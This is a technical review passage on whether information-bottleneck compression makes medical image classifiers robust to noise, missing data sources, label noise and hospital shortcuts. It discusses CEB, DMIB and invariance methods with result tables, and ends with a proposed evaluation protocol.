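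We therefore still lack good evidence that compression alone protects an image classifier from strong attacks. A hospital that needs this protection should start with adversarial training and accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary scans.

### Noisy images

Patients move during scans, and low-dose images are grainy. The evidence that bottlenecks improve robustness is stronger for these kinds of image corruption than for adversarial attacks. Adversarial tests often use gradients to search for the most damaging change to an image, so misleading gradients can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Tests on blurred or noisy images don't involve this search, so misleading gradients can't inflate their results.

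Fischer and Alemi tested ImageNet classifiers on 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, each at five strengths. For a standard 50-layer network trained without data augmentation, CEB cut the error rate under random noise from 71.3% to 65.4%, and under motion blur from 66.3% to 64.5%. Error on clean images also fell, from 24.0% to 22.8%, so the improvement under blur may mostly come from the classifier being better overall, but the improvement under noise is too large to explain that way.

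They also compared two CEB networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The corruption error score was 52.0 with strong compression (β = 0.5) and 61.2 with weak compression (β = 0.007). This comparison is more informative than one with an ordinary network because both networks have the noisy code. However, it covers only one pair of networks, and their training images already included changes in brightness and contrast, two of the corruptions tested. Neither experiment used medical images.

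### DMIB and useless data sources

A medical classifier may also receive an entire data source that contains nothing useful. Fang and colleagues designed DMIB for this situation. The network works as follows:

1. A separate encoder turns each source, such as a CT scan or a set of blood tests, into a list of features.
2. DMIB joins the lists into one long list, f. In half of the training steps it hides one source, so that the network learns to manage without it.
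3. Two layers with dropout compress f into a shorter list and then expand it to its original length. The result is f*.
4. A classifier makes the diagnosis from f*.

With CT and clinical data, f has 2,048 numbers and the shorter list has 1,024. Fang and colleagues start from the information bottleneck objective but do not estimate or penalise mutual information, because they consider it intractable in many dimensions. They expect the narrow layer, dropout and hidden sources to remove irrelevant information instead, but none of these puts a measurable limit on how many bits get through.

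The part of the loss that comes from information theory works in the other direction. This *sufficiency loss* discourages the network from discarding useful information:

KL(p(y|f)‖p(y|f*)).

The loss compares the diagnosis predicted from the full features, f, with the one predicted from f*. If f gives a 0.9 probability of severe disease and f* gives 0.6, the loss is 0.23 nats. Fang and colleagues multiply it by 10 for their COVID-19 data, giving 2.3. If the true probabilities of the diagnosis given f and f* always match, f* has lost no information about the diagnosis. In practice, the loss compares the network's estimates of these probabilities, so it can't preserve information that the full-feature classifier failed to use.

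Fang and colleagues tested DMIB on four datasets. Three are the COVID-19 (iCTCF), breast cancer (BRCA) and Alzheimer's disease (ROSMAP) datasets that SMILE also used. With iCTCF, they predicted severity and also distinguished the patients from 529 people without COVID-19. The fourth, ITAC, is a private dataset of 566 hospital patients with COVID-19, with CT scans and up to 18 clinical features. They used it to predict death within 10 days.

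On the two COVID-19 datasets, Fang and colleagues replaced the clinical data with random numbers and kept the CT scans. A robust method should then do about as well as one that uses only the scans. The table gives the AUC for each task.

| Method | Death within 10 days | Severity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans alone | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DMIB | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Simple joining of features | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
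| Dynamic weighting of sources | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Projection to a shared space | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Graph-based | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Attention | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

DMIB lost almost no performance, while attention fell to chance on one task. But joining the features without a bottleneck worked about as well as DMIB, so the abstract's claim that only DMIB retains its performance is wrong. DMIB leads by 0.02 on ITAC, but that test set has only about 113 patients.

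The test was also mild. On ITAC, a single random whole number between 0 and 100 replaced the patient's age. This noise also seems to have been present during training, which would let a network learn to ignore it and make the problem easier than a blood analyser that fails after the network is in use.

DMIB's advantage is clearer when the extra data include both useful and redundant measurements. With all the clinical features, its AUCs on the three tasks were 0.86, 0.82 and 0.89, compared with 0.83, 0.80 and 0.86 for the best competing method on each. On ITAC, its AUC stayed at 0.86 when the number of clinical features rose from 7 to 18, while the AUCs of four of the six competing methods fell by 0.01 to 0.03.

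The ablation suggests that the narrow layers alone did not improve classification. On ITAC, the AUC was 0.83 without a bottleneck, 0.83 with a bottleneck but no sufficiency loss, and 0.86 with both. On BRCA, accuracy was 81.4%, 81.1% and 86.0% in the same order. The complete version also trains each source's encoder separately, which contributed part of the gain. Fang and colleagues did not repeat the ablation with noise or remove the step that hides sources. That step could well account for much of the robustness, since Dong found that hiding sources during training made a network less dependent on any one of them.

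Wrong labels are a different kind of noise, and a bottleneck can make them more harmful. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?*, randomly corrupted half of the CIFAR-10 training labels. An ordinary network still reached 79.4% accuracy, while VIB with β = 0.01 scored 10.0%, the same as guessing. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the objective, which rewards information about the training labels, even wrong ones. That can't explain a complete collapse. By Wu and colleagues' formula, learning should be possible with this much label noise at any β below about 0.2, so the loose VIB bound or the optimisation probably caused the failure.

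### Why compression can keep a shortcut

A correlation that a classifier learned in training can fail to hold at a new hospital. A bottleneck doesn't prevent this, because its objective measures relevance only by the training labels.

Suppose that half the patients in the training data have cancer. The shape of the lesion agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time and so carries 0.53 bits of information about it. The training hospitals send most suspicious cases to scanner A, so the scanner type agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time and carries 0.71 bits. Shape and scanner are related only through the diagnosis. At the new hospital, shape is as reliable as before, but the choice of scanner is unrelated to disease.

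| What Z records | Bits kept | Useful bits in training | Objective at β = 0.3 | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner and shape | 1.58 | 0.83 | −0.35 | 95% | 50% |
| Scanner only | 1 | 0.71 | −0.41 | 95% | 50% |
| Shape only | 1 | 0.53 | −0.23 | 90% | 90% |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The best one-bit code records the scanner. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 50% at the new hospital, where shape would still have given 90%. No value of β makes the shape code score better than the scanner code, because both use 1 bit and the scanner predicts the training labels better.

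In this example, weaker compression doesn't improve accuracy at the new hospital either, but it makes the shortcut easier to repair. Below a β of about 0.2, the code that records both features scores best. When the features disagree, the decoder relies on the scanner, so accuracy at the new hospital is also 50%. But this code still contains the shape, so its AUC there is 0.70, and retraining the decoder on local scans could bring accuracy back to 90%. The one-bit code has an AUC of 0.5, and no new decoder can recover the shape from it.

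A random split of the training hospitals' data would not reveal whether the classifier relies on the scanner, because the scanner would predict the diagnosis just as well in the test set. Testing at other hospitals, as Zhang and colleagues did for breast ultrasound, can reveal this.

### Adding an invariance condition

If the training data come from several hospitals, differences between the hospitals can reveal a shortcut. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) combines the bottleneck with an invariance condition, which requires the same decoder to be the best possible at every training hospital.

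In the scanner example, the 95% agreement might be an average of 98% at one hospital and 92% at another. Scanner A would then imply a 98% probability of cancer at the first hospital and 92% at the second, and no single decoder can output both. Shape satisfies the condition because it implies 90% at both hospitals. If the scanner agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time at every training hospital, it would also satisfy the condition, and the shortcut would remain.

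Whether the condition helps depends on how much the genuine features reveal:

- **They contain all the information about the label.** Suppose shape always matches the diagnosis, and the scanner matches 95% of the time. The shape code then carries 1 useful bit at a cost of 1 bit, while adding the scanner costs another 0.29 bits and gains nothing. The bottleneck removes the scanner on its own. An invariance condition alone may not, because a classifier can give the scanner some weight and still make no training errors.
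- **The shortcut adds information about the label.** This is the situation in the table, where the bottleneck prefers the scanner and the invariance condition is necessary.
- **Both kinds of shortcut are present.** The network may then need the bottleneck and the invariance condition together.

Ahuja and colleagues prove versions of these results for linear models. When the shortcut adds information, their guarantee requires more than twice as many training environments as input features. If each hospital is one environment, a model with 50 features would require more than 100 hospitals.

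They also prove that no method can guarantee success in linear classification if the genuine features can take values outside the range seen in training. If the training data contain a gap between benign and malignant shapes, many boundaries through the gap fit equally well. Shapes from a new hospital's patients could fall in that gap, and the training data don't determine which boundary is right.

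Their training loss for neural networks is

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² + γ Var(Φ)],

where Rₑ is the prediction loss at hospital e, Φ is the network's output and w is a scaling factor set to 1. The middle term is large if rescaling the output would improve the loss at some hospitals. In the example, a classifier based on the scanner would need more confident outputs at the 98% hospital and less confident ones at the 92% hospital. The variance term replaces the entropy of the output, as in Kirsch and colleagues' simpler penalties.

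Ahuja and colleagues tested the combination on images whose misleading cues changed between training and testing. The first two datasets contain coloured digits. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With bottleneck | With invariance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit contains all the label information | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Colour adds label information | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
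| Terra Incognita, animals | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO, everyday objects | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The digit results match the theory. Where colour adds information, the bottleneck alone reached 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing between the two labels. On the other photographs, the bottleneck alone did best, and adding invariance reduced its benefit. Ahuja and colleagues think better tuning could help, and acknowledge criticism that this invariance penalty can fail in non-linear models. Medical labels are often uncertain from the image alone, so a breast classifier is probably closer to the second row than the first, but none of these experiments used medical data.

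### A minimal test protocol

A team that wants to claim robustness for a medical bottleneck network could test it as follows.

1. **Train fair comparisons.** Use the same baselines as in a fair test of accuracy: the same noisy network at β = 0, and an ordinary network with well-tuned dropout or weight decay.
2. **Hold out whole hospitals.** Choose β and all other settings without their data. Report AUC, sensitivity and specificity for each hospital separately, along with the Dice score if the network also segments.
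3. **Break known shortcuts.** Build a test set in which disease is equally common on every type of scanner, and report accuracy for each combination of scanner and diagnosis. A network that relied entirely on the scanner in the example would get every cancer on scanner A right and every cancer on scanner B wrong.
4. **Degrade the images.** Add realistic noise, blur and contrast changes at several strengths, including kinds that were absent from training.
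5. **Corrupt one data source at a time.** Replace it with noise or with another patient's data after training, and do not retrain. Compare the result with a network that never had that source.
6. **Attack the network thoroughly.** *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) recommends varied attacks, adapted to the defence, and a check that each has converged. For a noisy encoder, adapting the attack includes averaging over many draws of the code. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses four sizes of change and includes an attack that needs no gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to inflate its results. Include an adversarially trained network in the comparison, and count a scan as misclassified if any attack succeeds.
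7. **Check that the attacks work.** More steps should make an attack more successful, and attacks with full access to the network should generally beat those without it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses both checks. Accuracy should also fall to the level of guessing once the permitted change is large enough to erase the image. If it doesn't, the attack is too weak to support any claim of robustness.
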